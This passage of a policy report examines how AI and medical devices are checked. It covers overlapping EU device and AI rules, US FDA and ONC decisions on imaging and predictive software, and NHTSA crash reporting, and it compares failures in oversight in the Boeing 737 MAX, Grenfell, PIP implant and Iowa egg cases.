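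An auditor's pollution reading can be compared with a second reading from the same pipe, but much of a notified body's work is judgement, such as whether clinical evidence is good enough, and two honest assessors may disagree. AI software is in one way easier to recheck than a factory, though. An authority could take a random fifth of certified scan-reading products, run each on images the manufacturer has never seen, and compare the detection rates with those in the technical file. The Gujarat results suggest that such rechecks would work best if assessors were paid from a central fund and the manufacturer could not choose them. Nobody has tested whether rechecks alone would be enough.

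Under both the MDR and the AI Act, a notified body starts from a file in which the manufacturer has already explained why its product is safe. This resembles a nurse telling the colleague who will check a dose what it should be. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. An assessor could similarly test the software before reading the manufacturer's own results, though the AI Act does not require that order.

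OSHA's inspectors visit places where people are already working, so the workplace studies apply better to the national authorities that check products on the market than to notified bodies, which mostly assess products before sale.

None of these studies tested the removal of an overlapping AI rule. Nearly all of them changed how often, how honestly or how independently people checked, while the rules stayed the same. Better checking cannot replace a complementary requirement that lawmakers have deleted, because even an honest auditor with plenty of time has no reason to ask for training data if the law does not mention it. Once the high-risk duties begin, the EU could test the overlap directly by randomly choosing some AI scan readers for a second assessment under the AI Act's requirements. A team that had not seen the first assessment would carry out the second, and the EU would count the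 faults that only the second team found.

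## Records of AI products in use: medical software and automated vehicles in the United States

American hospitals and drivers have used AI products for years, and federal agencies collect reports of their failures. Officials and companies have cited these reports to argue that some requirements are unnecessary. But a failure is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it, and some of the requirements that agencies have dropped had made failures easier to notice.

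### The 2021 plan to exempt imaging software

Most medium-risk medical devices in the United States go through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer sends the FDA evidence that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and may not sell it until the agency agrees. On 15 January 2021, five days before the end of President Trump's first term, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed to exempt 83 types of medium-risk device and one unclassified type from 510(k). The list included several kinds of imaging AI, such as software that checks chest X-rays for disease, according to the American College of Radiology's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions* (2021).

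The FDA had already relaxed the requirement for some devices during the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS counted adverse event reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions linked to devices, from before and after those emergency exemptions. HHS argued that it could safely drop the requirement and save companies time and money, MedTech Dive reported.

HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal in April 2021, under a new administration, and gave their reasons in FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021). HHS had relied only on MAUDE counts and had used them carelessly. For 50 of the device types, it looked only at deaths. One of these had no reported deaths but 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions. HHS had also ignored recalls, which the FDA routinely considers, and some entries on its list were too garbled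 for readers to identify the device. The list even included a home ventilator. The FDA found no evidence that HHS had consulted it, or even told it about the plan.

Some developers had also opposed the exemption. Pear Therapeutics, which made treatment apps, said the proposal "endangers public health". A company that has already taken products through review may want its rivals to go through it too, so its objection is weaker evidence than it first appears.

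### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A more careful count of MAUDE reports would still have been a poor basis for the exemption. Hospitals and manufacturers do not report every failure, and the database does not record how often each device is used. A device could have no reports because it is safe, because few hospitals have bought it, or because nobody connected it with harm it caused.

Suppose hospitals have used a scan reader on 20,000 patients without reporting a serious error. If hospitals report every serious error, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by 20,000, or 1.5 errors per 10,000 scans. If they report only a share r of errors, the limit rises:

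highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of scans × r)

If 2% of errors are reported, the limit is 75 per 10,000. The software could have made 50 serious errors in those 20,000 patients, with a better than one-in-three chance that MAUDE would contain no reports of them. The 2% is invented, and calculating a real limit from MAUDE would have required knowing both the reporting rate and the number of scans.

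AuntMinnie's *FDA proposal to relax 510(k) rules on AI raises eyebrows* quotes Hugh Harvey, a British consultant on medical AI, who saw another problem in HHS's reliance on ten years of reports, since most imaging AI was only then reaching the market. Hogan Lovells added that companies new to the device market during the pandemic had not received specific instructions on how to report adverse events until September 2020. Some reports may therefore be missing from the database because companies did not know how to file them.

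AI also makes errors that do not look like accidents. Karandeep Singh, a physician then at the University of Michigan, warned in the Health Imaging article *Health tech experts caution FDA against waiving regulatory review* that problems with such software may take time to appear. For example, a missed tumour can be mistaken for an ordinary late diagnosis.

The FDA has used a broader test for exemptions since 1998. The agency considers whether a type of device has a history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether experts understand what makes it work safely, and whether changes would move it into another risk class. It also considers whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or whether the change would matter little. Unlike a nurse with a cracked syringe, a radiologist cannot see that a new version of a program has become slightly worse at finding small tumours.

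### A second attempt, by a manufacturer

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical images, asked the FDA for a narrower exemption. Its petition covered four types of radiology software, including programs that mark suspicious areas, help diagnose them, or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. The exemption would have let a company with clearance for one product sell others in the relevant category without a new review if it met further conditions, such as having a plan to monitor them after sale.

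On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied the exemption petition for radiology AI devices. It had received more than 45 comments by the deadline, most of them opposing the petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The RSNA, a radiology society, objected that the exemption was not limited to small changes. Products with a completely new design or data source could have reached patients without FDA review.

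Harrison.ai had argued, as HHS did in 2021, that few adverse events had occurred. According to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026), the FDA replied that failures such as false positives put patients at risk but are not recorded as adverse events. The agency added that its own reviews may have helped keep the number of recalls and adverse events down. If they did, we cannot infer from the good record of reviewed products how unreviewed ones would perform.

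To support its position, the agency reviewed its own files on every product it had cleared over several years in one category of detection software. It had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies had previously obtained authorisation for similar software. This is good evidence against Harrison.ai's main premise, that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product. It is weaker evidence that the reviews protected patients, since a company can sometimes end a hold by explaining its tests better without changing the product.

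Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that Harrison.ai and the FDA also disagreed over whether radiologists would notice if the software got worse. Harrison.ai said they would, because they see the same images. The FDA replied that radiologists often do not know the right answer either. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the spot is cancer, and if it is not, the patient has already had an unnecessary procedure.

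Refusing the exemption also has drawbacks. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article, cites a review that found that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU but only 8% in the United States. It adds that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but has US authorisation for only five. These figures suggest that American patients may be missing useful tools, but they do not show how well the extra products work. They are also in tension with manufacturers' complaints that EU rules are driving new devices to other markets first.

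The FDA suggested saving time by approving plans for future updates in advance, like the plans in the EU's proposed device reform. The agency then does not have to repeat its review of changes it has already considered, but a completely new product still needs its own review.

The refusal is somewhat significant because the FDA had reasons to agree. The Trump administration had told it to remove barriers for AI companies, and the new head of its digital health centre had worked for a subsidiary of Harrison.ai.

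### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are a more useful record than adverse events alone because a manufacturer has to acknowledge a problem and act on it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation.

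A recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use, so 182 recalls do not mean that hospitals stopped using a product 182 times.

The early timing of the recalls suggests that testing before sale missed some problems that soon became obvious in use. But part of the pattern may arise because the FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months cannot yet have had a recall in its third year. To find out whether AI devices tend to fail early, researchers would have to take devices authorised in the same year and follow each one for the same length of time.

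Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were concentrated among devices that reached the market with little or no clinical testing. The 510(k) procedure often allows this, because a manufacturer can show equivalence to an older product without running a trial on patients. A link between weak testing and recalls is therefore plausible, but most AI devices lack strong clinical evidence, whether or not they are recalled.

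In another study in the same journal, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023. Only 53, or about 8%, reported data from prospective studies, which collect results from patients after the study begins. Even if testing had no effect on recalls, we would expect about 92% of recalled devices to lack such data. It is more useful to compare the recall rates of tested and untested devices that do similar jobs and have been on sale equally long.

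Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for only 36 of the 691 devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Forty devices had been recalled, so at least four recalled devices had no adverse event report. Anyone judging the devices by adverse events alone, as HHS did in 2021, would have missed those recalled devices.

Recall counts are also biased. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Perhaps these companies rush products to market to please investors. They also tend to have more customers and larger safety departments, so they are more likely to hear about a fault. A small company with few customers could have no recalls even if its product is worse.

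### Hospitals lose a label for predictive software

While the FDA was defending its reviews, another part of HHS, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), decided to remove an AI requirement. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Many record systems include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

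Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each AI tool, in a label often called a model card. These include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers have also had to manage each tool's risks. The HTI-5 rule of October 2026 removed both requirements, as Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so both still apply.

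The office had proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. In the end, it removed 14 and revised seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back, but the office still removed the AI label requirement.

ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the changes as part of the president's deregulation drive, which includes an order telling agencies to remove ten rules for each new one. HHS expects the whole rule, not just the label changes, to save $1.55 billion,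 according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

A large majority of those who commented on the AI change opposed it. Some replied that busy doctors were never the label's main readers. They said the hospital committees that choose software and the safety teams that check whether it works need to know how a developer tested its product. If they are right, the office looked at the wrong readers when it measured the label's usefulness.

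Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large supplier of medical record systems, on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The software gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported. Chance alone would give 50%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the software missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

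The researchers could tell that the tool was underperforming partly because they could compare Epic's figure with their own. The label showed that kind of figure to every hospital that used certified software. After December, a hospital can still demand it in a contract. A large university hospital will probably get it, but a small rural one may have neither the bargaining power nor anyone who knows what to ask for.

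The label therefore looks like a complementary requirement for many of these tools. An FDA review could serve some of the same purposes, but many decision-support tools never go through one. Nonalgorithmic points out that the only federal rule left for those tools is the one against discrimination. A sepsis alert that performs equally badly for all patients may not breach that rule.

### Decision support outside the FDA's review

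Meanwhile, the FDA was narrowing its own oversight. On 6 January 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary announced at a consumer electronics show that the agency would regulate digital health products more lightly. KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* links the move to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI and promote its use.

The change included new guidance on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors. A 2016 law excludes some of this software from device regulation if doctors can check the basis of its advice themselves and need not rely mainly on the program. The law does not exclude software that analyses medical images, which still needs FDA review. Earlier guidance had treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to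 enforce device requirements against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

A sensible argument for this is that forcing a developer to add a second treatment that no doctor should choose would make the software worse. But a tired doctor may find a single answer harder to question than a list, and the software is left unreviewed because the doctor can question it. The FDA could have tested this by giving doctors both versions with some deliberate mistakes, much as researchers did with nurses and medicine doses.

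Lighter regulation also leaves fewer records of problems. Developers do not normally send the FDA adverse event reports or recall notices for software that the agency does not treat as a device. A later search of MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for devices, would therefore find few problems with decision support software, and somebody could cite that result as evidence that the lighter regulation was safe.

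The two agencies' decisions are easier to defend separately than together. ONC dropped its label partly because it regarded algorithm safety as the FDA's job, but nine months earlier the FDA had chosen to reduce its own oversight of some software. The policy is still developing. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

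### Fewer reports of crashes

Car crashes are easier to notice than missed tumours, but investigators still need to know whether a computer was driving. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, drive without anyone supervising. Companies had to report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it had handed control back to the driver just before the crash.

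The regulator loosened the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. For driver assistance, companies no longer had to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. They still had to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, companies could leave out minor crashes with property damage below $1,000. They also got five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one.

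The Department of Transportation said the changes would focus reporting on critical safety information and remove "unnecessary and duplicative" requirements. Some reports were duplicates, because a vehicle manufacturer and the company operating its driving software could both have to report the same crash, which then appeared twice in the data. One company could report for both without losing information, as long as its report was complete.

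Reports of crashes in which a vehicle was towed are not duplicates in the same sense. The police may record such a crash, but an officer often cannot tell whether driver assistance was on. An insurer knows the repair cost and may not know much more. If no other record shows whether driver assistance was on, dropping the federal report loses that information. The regulator could reasonably argue that these crashes were too minor to justify the paperwork, but that argument is about burden and seriousness rather than duplication.

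Reuters reported in December 2024 that the incoming administration's transition team wanted to abolish the crash-reporting requirement. Tesla also opposed the requirement. By Reuters' count, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data up to mid-October. Tesla thought the data made it look unusually dangerous, because its cars send crash information to the company automatically while some competitors may never hear about a crash. That objection is fair, and it is also a reason to get better data from the competitors.

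Former NHTSA employees told Reuters that the reports had been pivotal to the Autopilot investigations that led to recalls in 2023. They said the agency could not easily detect patterns without the reports. The 2025 revision was much milder than the abolition they feared, since it still required reports of the worst crashes. But patterns often appear first in minor crashes, because there are more of them. If cars begin to hit parked vehicles after a software update, several may need towing before anyone is badly hurt.

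The change can also make a worsening record look like an improvement. Suppose cars using one driver-assistance system have 100 reportable crashes in a year, and 40 of them are reportable only because of the towing rule. After the rule changes, the company would report only 60 of the same 100 crashes. If every kind of crash also increased by half, there would be 150 crashes, but the company would report only 90. The reported total would fall by 10% from the previous year.

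### Comparisons the records could support

Of these cases, only the crash-reporting order provides data that can be compared before and after the change. Researchers can limit the comparison to categories that companies had to report in both periods, such as crashes that set off an airbag. This avoids the false improvement in the example, but it leaves fewer crashes to study and excludes the minor ones.

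Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how far the cars drove, and the federal order collects crash reports but not the miles driven with each system switched on. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so anyone can calculate a crash rate for its taxis. The same calculation for driver assistance would require manufacturers to publish the miles driven with the system on, preferably by type of road, because drivers use these systems most on motorways, where crashes per mile are less frequent.

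Even then, the comparison would mostly show how the technology had changed. The 2025 revision altered what companies had to report, so it could affect safety only indirectly, for example by delaying an investigation. To detect that effect, researchers would need to know how quickly the regulator found faults before and after June 2025, but the regulator opens too few investigations for a reliable average.

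Researchers cannot make this comparison for the 2021 device exemptions or the Harrison.ai petition, because the FDA kept its reviews in place. The decision-support guidance did change the rules, but no public list identifies the programs that avoided review because of it. The FDA could create one by asking developers to register these programs in a short online form. Researchers could then test a sample on patient records and compare the results with those of similar programs the FDA had reviewed.

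HTI-5 offers a better opportunity, because the labels are still available. Hospitals could save them before 28 December and measure how each tool performs now. Some hospitals will keep requiring the same information in their contracts. If they and the hospitals that don't require it tracked the same tools for two years, researchers could see whether hospitals without labels took longer to notice a decline in performance. Hospitals that ask for labels probably watch their software more carefully anyway, so researchers would have to allow for that.

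All of these studies would need a measure of error that does not depend on someone filing a report. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has accidentally provided an example by testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before patients receive them. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not approved (22 of every 38).

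A clinician can be wrong too, so not every changed decision was a software error. But the two approval rates come from the review process, so they don't depend on anyone filing a complaint. For a scan reader, hospitals could store what the software flagged for each patient, what the radiologist concluded and what a later biopsy or scan showed. They would also need to follow up some patients whom both the software and the radiologist judged healthy, because tumours that both missed would otherwise not be counted.

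## Accident investigations: checks removed, delegated or left to someone else

Incident databases miss failures that nobody reports. Accident investigators start from a known failure and work backwards, often with access to internal documents. They can establish who was supposed to check a product, what that person saw and why the danger got through. Official bodies have investigated two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Grenfell Tower fire, a fraud by a French maker of breast implants and a salmonella outbreak from American eggs. None involved machine learning, but in each one a check had been delegated, postponed, based on someone else's evidence or left to another body.

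### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Both aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

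Boeing had to analyse the risks of the MCAS software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft. American law lets the FAA delegate part of this work to a manufacturer's employees, who then act on the agency's behalf. The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to review what had happened. The panel found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans, and more later. The agency initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated that too.

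Boeing had designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, but meanwhile extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. It did not add the extension to the certification plans, and it scattered the description of MCAS across several documents. The final flight manual omitted MCAS, so the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements could not properly assess whether pilots needed to know about it.

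Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds of a malfunction. In that time, MCAS would move the horizontal tail by just over one degree, which a pilot should be able to counteract. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind this assumption, and several studies suggested that pilots often take longer. Boeing rated a false activation as less than hazardous, so its safety analysis did not have to include the more rigorous methods that could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

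The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But most aviation authorities use delegation, and the panel concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly.

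Other investigators emphasized different problems. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the delegated staff enough independence. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

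Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, had also approved the aircraft. Its head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that an agreement with the United States, in place since 2011, had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved. EASA concentrated on the features that others had highlighted as new, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA wrote in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as novel or critical. This second check therefore depended on the first to identify what needed checking.

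After the crashes, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review and found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail without any command from the pilots, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. EASA also banned the MAX from certain high-precision approaches in Europe, because Boeing had not suitably tested sensor failures during those approaches and EASA's simulator results were not good enough.

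This later review is good evidence that an independent second check can find what the first one missed. It is less clear how much a routine second check would have found in 2017, before the crashes showed EASA where to look and the grounding of the fleet gave it time to do so. Independent checks can also slow certification. Ky warned that EASA's closer scrutiny of American aircraft would delay their approval, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*.

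### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Combustible panels had been fitted during a recent refurbishment. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) blamed many parties. Building's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* sums up the causes as decades of government failure, a slapdash construction culture and dishonesty by the companies that made the materials.

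England's building regulations set broad aims for fire safety, and official guidance called Approved Document B explains how to meet them. Builders and inspectors relied on the guidance to decide what was acceptable, much as harmonised standards are used in EU product law. After a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009, the coroner recommended a review of the guidance, particularly on how fire spreads over the outside of a building. The responsible department had not carried out that review when Grenfell Tower burned.

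Inside Housing's *Complacent government well aware of cladding risks before Grenfell fire* reports that officials partly blamed the delay on the government's drive to cut red tape and its one-in, one-out rule. Eric Pickles, the minister in charge for much of that period, told the Inquiry that the fire guidance had been exempt. The Inquiry did not accept this, because his own officials had "flatly contradicted" him. It concluded that deregulation had so dominated the department's thinking that even matters affecting people's lives were ignored or delayed.

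The government had failed to improve a fire check after learning that it was inadequate. Nobody had repealed the check, so a list of repealed rules would not show this failure.

Deregulation was only part of the explanation. In 2001, ten years before the one-in, one-out rule began, a government-funded test showed that panels of this general type burned fiercely. The department had planned to publish revised guidance only in 2016–17, and contractors finished the cladding at Grenfell in 2016. Even on that timetable, the guidance would probably have come too late for this building, though it could have protected others.

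Another check, certification by a private body, depended on the honesty of the panels' manufacturer. The manufacturer withheld poor fire-test results from that body, and the certificate then reassured people who might otherwise have asked more questions.

The Inquiry thought responsibility for construction was already too fragmented, so it proposed a single regulator reporting to one minister rather than more overlapping bodies.

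### PIP breast implants

Jean-Claude Mas founded the breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in France in 1991 (Medical Xpress, 2013). PIP filled many of its implants with a silicone gel that it had not declared to regulators. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the testing companies that the TÜV-Verband represents.

Under the EU directive that preceded the MDR, a notified body approved the design file for such an implant and certified the manufacturer's quality management system (GMP Review, 2012). PIP's file named an approved gel. TÜV Rheinland audited the company but did not test the implants. It never visited a PIP site unannounced, so the company could make its factory match its paperwork before auditors arrived.

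The French medicines agency eventually uncovered the fraud by monitoring implants in use and then inspecting the factory. In late 2009 it noticed that PIP implants were rupturing more often. Its inspection in March 2010 found the wrong materials, and it suspended sales on 29 March.

Other authorities had looked at PIP before. ANSM's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2020), the French government's review of its own record based on official archives, dates the first official concerns to 1996, when a request for an inspection led to special surveillance of the company. Australia's regulator, the TGA, spent three days auditing PIP's manufacturing and quality-control site in November 2003, but the fraud did not come to light for another six years. A second regulator's visit may add little if the company can deceive both sets of auditors in the same way.

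Courts have disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. One French court ordered it to pay compensation, on the grounds that notified bodies perform a public role. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the court found that TÜV's checks on the gel were not thorough enough and criticised the lack of unannounced visits. The company's lawyers had argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

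FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports one successful appeal. German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The company's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* adds that criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. It also cites a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. The court held, however, that they must act if they have evidence that a device may not comply.

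These summaries of the rulings are the company's own, but the rulings are real. They make the case more worrying for policy because, if TÜV Rheinland did everything the law required, a notified body could follow the rules and still certify a product whose main ingredient was not the one listed in its file.

The physical harm was smaller than many people first feared. The British regulator, the MHRA, reported that tests around the world had found no evidence of a significant health risk from the gel. But women had received implants that broke more often and contained unapproved material.

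In September 2013, the European Commission responded by telling notified bodies to carry out random unannounced audits and check whether manufacturers had substituted raw materials. The device reform now before Parliament would allow unannounced audits only when there is a specific cause. The PIP case shows the weakness of that condition, because there was little obvious cause for a surprise visit until the implants began to rupture more often, after surgeons had been using them for years.

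### The American egg recall

In August 2010, egg producers in Iowa recalled more than 500 million eggs that might have contained salmonella. Authorities linked the eggs to over 1,900 illnesses in 11 states. Wright County Egg, the company at the centre of the outbreak, had many inspectors around it. Several organisations each had part of the evidence but none acted on it, so this case gives more reason than any of the others to doubt that overlapping oversight protects people.

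The FDA was responsible for safety in the barns where hens laid the eggs. At the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), one agency graded eggs for quality, another regulated storage temperatures and labels, and a third ran a laboratory that identified salmonella. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012) and press reports together show what each organisation knew or did.

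| Organisation | What it knew or did before the recall | Why it did not act |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Had never visited the company's barns | Did not regularly inspect egg farms |
| USDA laboratory | Knew of a positive salmonella test from the barns more than four months earlier | Kept customers' results confidential |
| USDA animal-welfare auditor | Saw rodents and piles of manure in the barns two weeks earlier | Had no duty to report them |
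| USDA graders | Noted insects at the packing plant 30 times in three months | Graded quality and could not enter the barns |
| USDA food safety agency | Dealt with repeated breaches of the storage temperature limit | Considered the risk low and avoided tougher penalties |
| State of Iowa | Did not inspect the site | Knew that a USDA inspector was there full time |
| Private auditor | Inspected three of the six packing sites | Had no contract to inspect the barns |

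The graders worked at the packing plant seven days a week, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. CBS News' *USDA Report Cites Egg Farm for "Bugs" 30 Times* reported that the barns were about fifty feet away. When FDA inspectors finally arrived in August, they found live mice in the laying houses, according to CIDRAP's *FDA reports show multiple biosecurity gaps at two egg farms*.

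Iowa's explanation is a real example of what theorists call shirking between agencies. The state knew someone else was on site and stayed away, but that person was doing a different job. In Investigate Midwest's *Cracks in the system* (2013), a USDA spokesman said, "We look strictly at the quality of the egg, not the safety."

Shoppers could easily have thought otherwise, because the USDA's grade mark went on more than 230 million of the recalled eggs, and the regulation behind the mark defined an egg's "condition" to include its fitness for human food. A check that covers less than people believe can make things worse if it leads them to think nobody else needs to look. The private audit had a similar flaw. Meat+Poultry's *AIB responds to inspection at Wright County Egg* reported that the auditor, AIB International, concluded that the packing sites it visited met its standards, but Food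 Safety News' *Egg on Their Faces* (2010) notes that the egg company had not hired it to inspect the barns.

The USDA Office of Inspector General blamed a lack of coordination. In 1998 the president had ordered the two departments to work together on food safety. Their 1999 plan instead divided the work, giving the FDA the barns and the USDA the packing and processing plants. The USDA's food safety agency then treated egg safety as mainly the FDA's job, although the department's lawyers concluded in 2011 that it had the power to inspect barns too. The auditors thought the USDA might have limited the recall and the illnesses by sharing what it knew.

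A warning in April 2010, when the laboratory learned of the positive test, might have brought FDA inspectors to the farm sooner, but it would not automatically have stopped the egg sales. The FDA's new egg safety rule applied to the largest producers only from July, about three months later. Even under that rule, a company with a contaminated barn could keep selling eggs while it tested up to 1,000 of them.

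Some evidence also suggests that the graders improved sanitation. In a 2001 pilot project, officials visited 58 packing companies, rated sanitation "less than fair" at 17 of them, and found significantly more sanitation errors where no grader was present. Graders may have made companies more careful, or cleaner companies may have been more willing to pay for grading. Either way, the graders' power was limited. One USDA official recalled seeing sewage come up through a floor drain where workers were packing eggs. He stopped the use of the grade mark there, but the company kept packing ungraded eggs in the same place.

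The agencies responded mainly by sharing more information. Companies that pay for grading must now tell the grader about a positive salmonella test, and the graders' agency and the FDA agreed to report serious sanitation problems to each other. This was cheaper than adding another inspector and dealt more directly with what had gone wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

The four disasters involved different kinds of failure, and the remedy for one would not necessarily fix another.

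| Failure | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost complementary check: nobody covers a known hazard | The unfinished review of England's fire guidance | Write the missing rule, with a deadline |
| Lost duplicate check: a second reader of the same evidence disappears | The FAA's delegation of the MCAS safety documents | Keep an outside reviewer for critical systems |
| Dependent check: the second checker relies on the first or on the manufacturer | EASA's original approval of the MAX, and TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP | Let the checker gather its own evidence |
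| Diffused responsibility: each body leaves the hazard to another | The Iowa egg farm | Put one body in charge and require the others to report to it |

The categories overlap a little. The FAA's review of MCAS counts as a duplicate because its engineers would have read the same safety documents as Boeing's delegated staff. But the review panel found that those documents would not have made key details of the software clear to FAA experts. If the FAA had kept the review but only read what Boeing sent, its check might have been as dependent as EASA's. Its involvement would have helped mainly if its engineers had asked questions that the documents did not answer.

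Dependent checks are the most common failure here, especially if we include the certificate for the Grenfell panels. This fits the experiments on auditors in Gujarat, where independent measurements exposed false reports. Counting checks is therefore a poor way to judge a reform. Keeping medical devices under both the MDR and the AI Act would do little against a manufacturer that lies about its training data, unless the notified body uses its powers to examine the data or run its own tests.

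The machinery exemption most resembles the failure over England's fire guidance, because it leaves known hazards to be addressed in a later act. However, the Commission has a legal deadline, whereas the British department allowed its review to be delayed for years. The Commission's original proposal for medical devices sets no deadline, which makes it more like the British case.

The egg case shows that overlapping oversight can fail. Seven organisations in the table had some connection with the company, and it isn't clear that an eighth would have helped. For medical AI, the EU reduces the risk of authorities leaving checks to each other by normally having one authority oversee both the device and its AI. Oversight of predictive software in American hospitals is closer to the egg case, because ONC left algorithm safety to the FDA while the FDA was narrowing its own oversight.

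### What accident reports cannot show

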